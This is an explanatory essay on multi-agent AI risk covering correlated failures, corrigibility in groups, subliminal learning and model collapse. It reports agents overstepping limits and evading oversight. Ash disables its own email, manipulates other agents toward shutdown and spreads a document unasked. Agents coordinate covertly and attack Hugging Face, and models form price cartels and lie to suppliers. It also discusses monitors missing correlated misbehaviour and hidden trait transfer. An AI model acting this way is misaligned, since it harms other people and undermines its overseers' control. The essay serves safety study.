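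Many of the failures needed only one agent and one person. For example, an agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret that someone had asked it to keep. But some failures spread to other agents.

One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and added "holidays" on which special rules applied. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

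In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and began designing a protocol for coordinating agents. Their token use was trivial, at less than 1% of what Anthropic's swarm used to look for vulnerabilities. But the agents had no instruction that would make them stop, and one of them set up a permanent background task to check for new messages.

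The agents also resisted some attacks and helped each other do so. A researcher tried to get one agent to broadcast a disguised instruction that would make other agents leak information and spread false news. The agent decoded the instruction, recognised the attack and refused. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

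*Agents of Chaos* has no single-agent baseline either. Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities without trying to estimate how often they occur, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study therefore shows that agents can pass on both bad instructions and warnings, but not which they pass on more often.

According to Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how misaligned ideas and behaviours spread from one agent to another, and found the risk easy to mitigate for now.

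EleutherAI's idea of a reproduction number shows why a fairly crude defence could be enough to stop a bad instruction from spreading between agents. Suppose each affected agent would pass the instruction to three others. A filter that blocks 80% of these messages reduces the reproduction number to 0.6, and the instruction dies out. If each affected agent would pass it to ten others, the same filter reduces the number only to two, and the instruction keeps spreading. A defence that works in a small test may therefore fail when agents have more contacts.

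Anderson suggests that the finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the spread of ideas realistically, because experimenters have to guess which ideas would arise and catch on among real agents. He also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on a route that would be much harder to filter, in which agents influence each other through hidden associations in text that looks harmless.

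### Waiting for permission

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it or switch it off. Researchers have worked out mathematically when a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, and they have done this for few other safety properties.

They start from the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). The agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth u, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but the agent doesn't. Waiting is useful to the agent because the person can block a harmful action. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as both alternatives.

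Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the person sometimes makes mistakes, and use a number β that is larger for a less reliable person. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

In other words, the agent waits if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person enough.

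Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents were off. They define group corrigibility using the Nash equilibria in which no agent randomises. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is such an equilibrium and if, in every such equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. An agent acts if it launches its campaign without giving the manager a chance to stop it. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is then 0.5, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

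The table gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's, for each combination of choices. It leaves out switching off, which is never the best choice here.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does slightly better by acting, whether agent 2 acts or waits. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting. The only equilibrium is for both to bypass the manager, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

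The proof depends on how much an agent's action adds to what the others are already doing. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the value when both agents act. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's action adds

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 is corrigible in this situation exactly when z passes the single-agent test. If the values of the two actions add up, then f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ and z = u₁, so the test is the same as if agent 1 were alone. The test is also unchanged if agent 2 waits, because agent 2's contribution cancels out when agent 1 compares its options. Agents that are corrigible alone therefore remain corrigible together when values add up, and the argument extends to any number of agents.

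With the shared budget, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects z to average 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit is now 0.16, so agent 1 fails the test by a wide margin.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break composition. For example, an agent with a mean of 0.4 passes the test alone but fails if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, since 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5. An agent further from the limit, with a mean of 0.2, would still wait despite the bonus. Requiring a safety margin in the single-agent test therefore gives some protection against small interactions, though not large ones such as the shared budget.

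An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which expectations matter more. Two countries' cyber-defence agents detect a threat. If both wait for approval, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act. If one agent made a believable promise to wait, the other would wait too. Such a promise wouldn't help with the advertising campaigns, because there agent 1 prefers to act even if it is certain that agent 2 will wait.

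These results are about idealised agents that calculate expected values, choose at the same time and can't communicate. Language-model agents may not reason like this. The result also requires a fallible overseer. If the manager always chose the best option available, waiting would never leave the agents worse off, however the campaigns affected each other.

A company may be able to create the conditions under which corrigibility composes. If each campaign had its own budget and reached different customers, total profit would be the sum of the campaigns' separate profits. In this model, two agents that each waited for the manager when tested alone would then also wait when run together.

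## Whether similar systems fail together

Two advertising agents with separate budgets and customers don't affect each other. But if both run on the same model, and that model misreads a new advertising rule, both campaigns break the rule on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because of something they share, whether or not they interact.

### The beta factor

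Nuclear engineers met this problem with backup equipment. A reactor may have two emergency generators so that it can survive the loss of one, but the same bad batch of fuel can stop both. In the 1970s, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction. A share β of each generator's failures strikes all the generators at once, and the rest strike each generator independently. If each generator fails with probability p, then approximately

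P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and the failures are independent, both generators fail with probability 0.0001. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, eleven times as high. Even a β of 0.01 roughly doubles the probability for independent failures. A third generator barely helps, because the shared failures alone have a probability of 0.001. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures at many plants. The model is crude because a real shared cause might stop only three generators out of four. Later models allow for this.

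A shared cause doesn't change the average number of failures. If two retailers each have a 1% chance of running out of beds in a given week, and a shortage costs each of them $10,000, their expected losses total $200 a week whatever β is. Modelling each retailer separately would give the right total unless a simultaneous shortage did extra harm, for example because a hospital could no longer buy from one retailer when the other had run out. If that extra harm came to $1 million, its expected cost would be $100 a week with independent failures and about $1,100 with a β of 0.1. An assessor therefore needs to know whether anyone relies on one system when another fails, even if nobody designed it as a backup.

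### Six reactors on one coast

Although they used such models for equipment inside a reactor, nuclear assessors usually assessed one reactor at a time, even at plants with several.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and they made each other's accidents worse. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged the cables that workers had laid to bring power to reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ducts into reactor 4's building and exploded there. But sharing power also saved reactors 5 and 6, because a surviving generator at reactor 6 could supply both.

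An assessment of one reactor can account for a tsunami and still be too optimistic if it counts on a spare generator that another reactor's assessment also counts on. Both assessments may be reasonable alone, but the site will be one generator short in a flood. Two retailers could make the same mistake if each planned to hire the same few temporary buyers whenever its AI purchasing agent failed.

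The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident called for assessments of natural hazards to consider their effects on several reactors at once. In 2019, the agency published a technical approach to assessing whole sites. Assessors look for shared equipment and staff, and for events that can affect several reactors. They then estimate how often, per year of the site's operation, an accident would damage one reactor or more than one. The approach builds on the existing models of single reactors, though it makes large corrections to them.

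Copies of a language model may run in thousands of companies, possibly without any of them knowing who else uses it, whereas a nuclear site has a fence and usually one operator.

### The same wrong answers

Language models from different companies may make the same mistakes because their developers use similar methods and much of the same training text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in multiple-choice test results. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

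Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because unrelated students would also tend to pick the most tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline that accounts for how strongly each question's wrong answers attract the other models. It also has each model answer every question five times, since a model's answers can vary.

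Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company made little difference to how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

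A retailer that buys its auditing agent from a different vendor may not avoid shared mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, the marking model overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

A risk assessor usually cares more about whether two systems fail at the same time than about whether they give the same wrong answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this for 15 models. On a mixture of tests, the correlation between two models' failures averaged 0.53 within a provider's model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. For rare failures, this correlation is nearly equal to β. If two agents each failed 1% of the time and their failures had a correlation of 0.46, they would fail together 0.47% of the time, 47 times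 as often as independent agents.

Risk modellers can't use that figure directly, because a test with a few questions that are hard for almost every model will produce a high correlation, and deployed agents may encounter a different mix of easy and hard cases.

Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that a larger group fails together. If three auditing agents each miss half of all bad contracts, and any two of them both miss a quarter, every pair looks independent. Yet all three could miss the same contract a quarter of the time, or never. If the three were fully independent, this would happen an eighth of the time.

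Chen found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All of the models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found that it was more common for every model to fail the same question when the models had to write their own answers than when they had multiple choice. One of many models may guess a multiple-choice answer correctly by luck, but purchasing agents rarely have four options to guess from.

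The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models made predictions on 568 questions, and each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation here may not mean a shared flaw. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although one group of other models averaged 0.90. The correlation between Claude and Gemini in the forecasting study was 0.74, so an assessor can't use one value of β for two vendors on every task.

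### When both firms choose the better algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, it can do harm even if nothing breaks down. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, and Kleinberg and Raghavan used hiring as their example.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms choose in random order from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. If that candidate is still available, a manager picks them half the time, and the managers' mistakes are independent. An algorithm ranks the candidate first 60% of the time and second another 12% of the time.

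| Who chooses | Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| A manager at each firm | 37.5% | 75% |
| A manager at one, the algorithm at the other | 35% with the manager, 45% with the algorithm | 80% |
| The algorithm at both firms | 36% | 72% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm uses. But when both use it, each has a lower chance of success than when both use managers. If the algorithm overlooks the candidate for the first firm, it usually overlooks them for the second too, whereas a second manager would have judged them independently. Testing the algorithm alone would correctly show that it is more accurate than a manager, but if both firms adopted it for that reason, they would end up in the worst row of the table.

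If the algorithm put the candidate in its top two more than 75% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Accuracy can therefore make up for monoculture, although the most accurate models also tend to share more of their errors.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar labour market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so these figures don't show how many the models wrongly excluded. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more choice.

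### Eighteen branches called "mvp-game-loop"

Agents that run on the same model can also make the same choice when many others would work. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their own copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked for each agent in a swarm to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

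The same habit that produced duplicate names caused a more serious problem when agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

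The agents probably chose the same solution because they were alike, and their requests then interfered with each other, as in the chair shortage. The experiment can't separate these two causes of the failure because it had no comparison group of different models. People might also have overloaded the queue, though perhaps less quickly.

Some of these failures have simple remedies. Computer networks have long avoided repeated collisions by making each machine wait a random time before it tries again, and a developer could give agents the same rule. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Neither remedy would help with a mistake that none of the agents recognises.

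### One trigger and ten thousand agents

Anderson thinks that misalignment can be a common-cause failure. Anderson is concerned about models that behave well in most situations and badly in a few, rather than a system that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. If many agents work in the same codebase or read the same website, something there that makes one of them misbehave may do the same to the rest, even if they don't persuade each other or plan anything together.

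Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each of which misbehaves on one day in 10,000. If every copy has its own triggers, about one misbehaves each day, and the company soon learns about the problem. If they all share one trigger, no copy misbehaves for 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 misbehave on the same day. A test of one copy can't distinguish these cases, because the rate for each copy is the same.

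Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment of this kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it occurs in conditions so narrow that training and evaluation might miss it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic estimates each part of the risk by multiplying the probability of the misalignment, the harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It considers the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment low, but is less confident in this estimate than in the one for the pervasive kind.

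One of its reasons is that current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps a catastrophe would require. Another is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, so Anthropic would probably detect at least one and act on it.

Correlated failure supports the second argument in one respect, because more misbehaving copies give a monitor more to notice. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching any one attempt, and its misses are independent, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of twenty. But the misses may be correlated too. If half of possible triggers lead to behaviour that the monitor can't recognise, its chance of catching anything is at most 50%, however many attempts there are. thezvi reports that Anthropic's main monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, which belong to the same family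 as the models they watch. Anderson recommends monitors from other families. That should help, but perhaps not much, because the studies by Kim and Chen found only small differences between companies.

Timing is a further difficulty. If attempts are spread over weeks, Anthropic can correct the problem after detecting the first one, but it would have much less chance to do so if thousands of copies acted within an hour.

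There is some evidence that separate copies go wrong in the same way. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found two faults that recurred with varying severity. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly, because its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and the company found out only in a later review.

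The two sides partly agree. Anderson regards Anthropic's assessment of present risk as broadly reasonable, and considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination between scheming agents. But he believes Anthropic underestimates very widespread failures, and he expects many of its arguments to weaken as models improve. Anthropic raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

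Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos. That report discussed misalignment spreading between copies after deployment, but its sections on overall risk didn't mention this. A key reason for reassurance was that Mythos was poor at carrying out long-term plans unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agrees for now but expects this barrier to disappear soon. The limitation is also less reassuring about a shared trigger, which requires no plan, than about a model that tries to spread its goals.

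### How much variety helps

The main counterargument is that deployed agents are less alike than agents in an experiment. They run on different models, have different instructions and memories, and do different jobs. For these reasons, Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its own experimental agents did, though still much less than people would in the same situation.

Benchmark results can exaggerate the danger because every model gets the same questions. Two purchasing agents may share a blind spot about a certain delivery clause and rarely meet that clause in the same week. If s is the share of weeks in which both agents face the same situation, ρ is the correlation between their failures when they do, and their failures are otherwise independent, then

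P(both fail) = p² + sρp(1 − p)

If two agents each fail with probability p = 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. The next table gives the probability that both fail for two copies that always fail in the same situations (ρ = 1) and for two models from different providers, using Chen's correlation of 0.46.

| Both agents face the same situation | Identical copies | Different providers |
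|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.0100 | 0.0047 |
| One week in 50 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

In this example, different situations reduce joint failures far more than different models do. This supports assessing agents separately, as long as s stays small. But s can jump when a supplier finds a message that fools one purchasing agent and sends it to all of them, or when a sudden shortage presents every retailer with the same decision. An average value of s from ordinary weeks would be too low for either case.

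Experiments could measure ρ under more realistic conditions. A researcher could expose groups of agents to the same event, such as a false rumour of a shortage, and vary whether the agents run on the same model and whether they share instructions and history. Comparing the four combinations would show how much each kind of variety reduces joint failures. The researcher should record how many agents fail in each run, since the correlations between pairs don't determine how often the whole group fails.

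Assessors can estimate s only from records of real use. To distinguish a joint failure rate of 0.0002 from one of 0.0001 at two standard errors, they would need about 80,000 weeks of data, which a single pair of agents would take about 1,500 years to produce. Companies would therefore have to pool their records, as nuclear operators do, and each entry would need the time of the failure, the model version and the situation that triggered it.

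Assessors could use such records to check whether failures rise after a model update. If a vendor updates a model on a Monday and failures rise that week at many unconnected companies that use it, but not at similar companies that use other models, the update is the likely common cause. Assessors could also use the number of companies affected to estimate directly how far one fault can reach.

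## Whether other training processes can be ignored

An assessor who tests a finished purchasing agent can often ignore how the vendor trained it, because the test measures the result. But the test covers only the current version, and training elsewhere can change both that agent and the agents it deals with while people still rely on the assessment. If customers see more failures the week a vendor updates the model behind its purchasing agents, the cause may be another company's training run months earlier.

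Training can link AI systems in three ways. One model's outputs can end up in another model's training data. Developers can train agents together or against each other, so that each learns habits from the other's behaviour. Deployed agents can also change the prices, records and news that later models learn from, even if no model is trained on another's text.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

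Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, is an efficient way to pass on useful abilities. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that it can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect they named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The sequences never mention cats, yet a student model trained on these sequences sometimes says that cats are its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open model from the Chinese developer Qwen.

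Training on any numbers might have changed the student, so researchers also train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) counts a trait as transferred only if it is more common in the student than in both the control and the original model. When the teacher was given simple instructions, traits transferred to a meaningful degree in one of the four models tested.

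Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change v gives the teacher its trait. To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's outputs by Jv, where J is a matrix of how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

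ηJᵀJv

where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with v is η|Jv|², which can't be negative. So the step never takes the student away from the teacher's trait in the space of weights, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Suppose a supplier's vendor trains a cheap pricing agent on a million prices quoted by an expensive one that tends to mislead buyers. Even if the vendor deleted every message and kept only the prices, the cheap agent might still pick up some of the tendency. A filter that looks for suspicious words would therefore miss it.

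Subliminal learning can pass on abilities too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters was right 97.6% of the time. A student built on the same model was trained only on the teacher's answers to 11,000 general instructions. Its accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student didn't improve.

### Whether the models must be related

If only closely related models could pass on hidden traits, a vendor could protect itself by taking its training data from another company's model. Much of the evidence supports this limit on transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family, Nemotron, counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between Qwen and another open model,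 OLMo, and reported no transfer in either direction. When the teacher was an OLMo model with a preference for dogs, the Qwen student chose dogs in 5.2% of its answers, down from 10.1% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Transfer between two models could also work better in one direction than in the other. The experiments used base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they don't show how often transfer happens between finished products. Still, an assessor can't rule out transfer merely because two models come from different companies.

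The training method may matter as much as the model family. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training small matrices added to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. A developer that retrains all the weights might then face less risk. In *Beyond Owls*, restricting LoRA to one part of the model nearly doubled the student's gain, to 32.5 points. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

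Testers may also look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A test for the teacher's exact fault could miss a related one. One alternative is to inspect the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from a student's LoRA changes, without the training data. A vendor could do this with its own model, but a retailer usually couldn't.

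*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) studies hidden associations that influence an agent through text it reads while working. This involves no training, so the agent's weights don't change. Wiping the agent's memory should remove such an influence, unless the vendor has already put the agent's conversations into a training set.

OpenAI treats descent from a misbehaving model as a risk. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model responsible and models derived from it. It now plans to test the alignment of models used only as teachers and to filter generated training data more strictly. Anderson warns that some influence may get through such filters if the model that wrote the data had encountered the incident.

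### Whether generated data make models collapse

A model that learns from generated data may also lose knowledge. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training data for the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits.

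When models learn from other models' output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one contract in 1,000 contains an unusual penalty clause, and a model learns from 1,000 contracts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the clause. If each later model learns only from 1,000 contracts written by the previous one, there is an 84% chance that the clause has vanished after ten generations, and it can't come back. Average performance might barely change, but a purchasing agent that was never trained on such a clause could sign a contract containing one without noticing the penalty.

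Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared two methods, replacing the old data in each generation and adding new data to it. For example, suppose a model only has to learn an average price. Each generation supplies 100 prices with a standard deviation of $10, so the first model's estimate has a standard error of $1. Each later generation draws its prices around the latest model's estimate.

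If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and the twenty-fifth model has a standard error of $5. If the batches accumulate, the new batch is only 1/n of the data in generation n, and the variance of the estimate is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The standard error therefore stays below $1.29 however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in small language models.

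Both results are right about the situations they describe, so the dispute is mostly about which situation resembles real training. Kazdan and colleagues later studied developers who keep all the data but can train on only a fixed amount of it, and found that model performance declined slowly rather than explosively. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argues, more pessimistically, that even a small, constant share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

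Current practice looks closer to accumulation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the training data included public web pages, private datasets and data generated by other models. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on nearly all of Anthropic's evaluations, so generated data have at least not caused a general collapse. But average scores can rise while a model forgets rare clauses, so these results are little evidence that it remembers them. If several vendors train on the same generated text, their agents may forget the same clauses, which would make their failures more correlated.

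### Agents trained to work for other agents

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to delegate. A model can use a collaboration tool to start several subagents, give them tasks and exchange information with them. Delegation is useful only if the subagents usually do what the agent in charge tells them, and models may keep following other agents' instructions even when no agent is in charge.

When OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning after the Hugging Face attack, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate during training, even with the collaboration tool switched off. An agent might leave a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it, infer that other agents were using the system, and start trading answers there. Training then rewarded this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication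 stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI believes the behaviour began because the agents generalised from training with the tool, where cooperation helped them. Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks subagent training played an important part in making agents defer to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim. It lists agents adopting each other's goals among the causes of the attack and acknowledges that OpenAI's agents weren't discerning enough about whom they worked with.

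Subagent training is a plausible but untested explanation for why the agents coordinated without permission. OpenAI examined records of models that had this training, but doesn't describe comparing them with otherwise identical models that lacked it. Agents might also learn to cooperate because it helps them finish hard tasks. Anderson would find this more worrying, because removing subagent training wouldn't fix it. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, but Anderson can only say that Anthropic probably uses similar training.

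A deferential purchasing agent might obey a supplier's pricing agent that writes "finance has approved this, please proceed". As long as the retailer knows to test for deference, it doesn't need to know how the vendor trained the purchasing agent, because a tester can check for deference with a script that sends unauthorised instructions.

Other kinds of joint training may produce other habits. If developers reward each agent according to its contribution, Anderson expects agents to claim too much credit or hide their work from the others. If developers limit how much text agents can exchange, the agents may develop a shorthand that people can't read. Adding a model that penalises bad behaviour may not help, since agents that get more reward by misbehaving could learn to do so more subtly.

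### Cartels among vending machines

Competitive training has the best-documented side effects, mostly observed in Vending-Bench Arena, where rival agents can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs, the company behind the Arena, also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent gets $500 to run a vending business for a simulated year.

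Without the business training and the training against hostile agents, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2 but earned much less.

| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Anderson therefore overstates the change by describing the cartels as having disappeared along with the lies and threats. Andon Labs could no longer find the deception or the attempts to gain power over others. Anthropic's account mentions dishonesty but doesn't specifically attribute the cartels to the training.

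This is still better evidence than a review of old reasoning, because Anthropic changed the training and the behaviour changed too. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Collusion also has other causes, since even simple Q-learning algorithms keep prices high without any training in business.

The improvement also didn't last in later models. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. TechFeed, summarising another outlet's article, reported that Claude Opus 5 colluded with rivals in an Arena round in July 2026. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had restored any of the old training. But Anthropic said in May that it was working on new training to make its models better at business without making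 them less ethical.

Vendors have a commercial reason to train their agents against other vendors' agents. If many suppliers use agents that bluff, a purchasing agent that never learned to deal with bluffing will lose money, and its vendor will want to train it against them. The suppliers' vendors may then retrain their own agents in response. This arms race can happen without the companies training their agents together, so an assessor who treats each vendor's training as an independent choice could miss it.

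### When retraining settles down

In the third kind of link, a deployed model changes the world that supplies its next training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) named this effect and gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data the world produces once that model is in use. Each time, the developer picks the settings that would have done best on the latest data, deploys them and collects new data. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the settings by some distance shifts the data by at most ε times that distance. Two more numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Its curvature in the settings is at least γ, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best choice, and β limits how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. Retraining converges to a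 single stable point if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose the purchasing agent forecasts the price of a chair by averaging recent quotes, which minimises squared error. Then γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. If the agent forecasts $60, suppliers quote $60 on average. If it forecasts more, suppliers notice that it accepts higher prices and raise their quotes. The table shows what happens if the first forecast is $80 and each extra dollar in the forecast raises quotes by either 50 cents or $1.20.

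| Forecast | Quotes rise by 50 cents | Quotes rise by $1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| After one retraining | $70.00 | $84.00 |
| After two | $65.00 | $88.80 |
| After three | $62.50 | $94.56 |

In the first case, the error halves each time and the forecast approaches $60. In the second, each forecast makes the next one worse, although the agent learns correctly from its data every time. Real prices would stop rising once customers refused to pay for the chairs, but an assessor can't use the condition to work out at what price that would happen.

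Retraining can settle on a stable forecast that leaves the retailer worse off. In the first case, if the retailer ignored its data and held the forecast at $40, quotes would average $50. Retraining would bring the forecast back to $60, where it would be accurate but the retailer would pay more.

Several learners can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose a retailer's quotes rise by 50 cents for each extra dollar in its own forecast and by 10 cents for each extra dollar in any other retailer's. If only one retailer retrains, its errors halve each time. If n retailers retrain, an error that they all share is multiplied by

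0.5 + 0.1(n − 1)

in each round. With five retailers this is 0.9, so the error slowly fades. With six it is 1 and the error never fades, and with seven it grows. This number is the spectral radius of the table of responses, the same measure that determines whether corrections to an isolated model converge. Narang and colleagues proved a general condition for several learners in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), and Piliouras and Yu have shown that their behaviour can even become chaotic.

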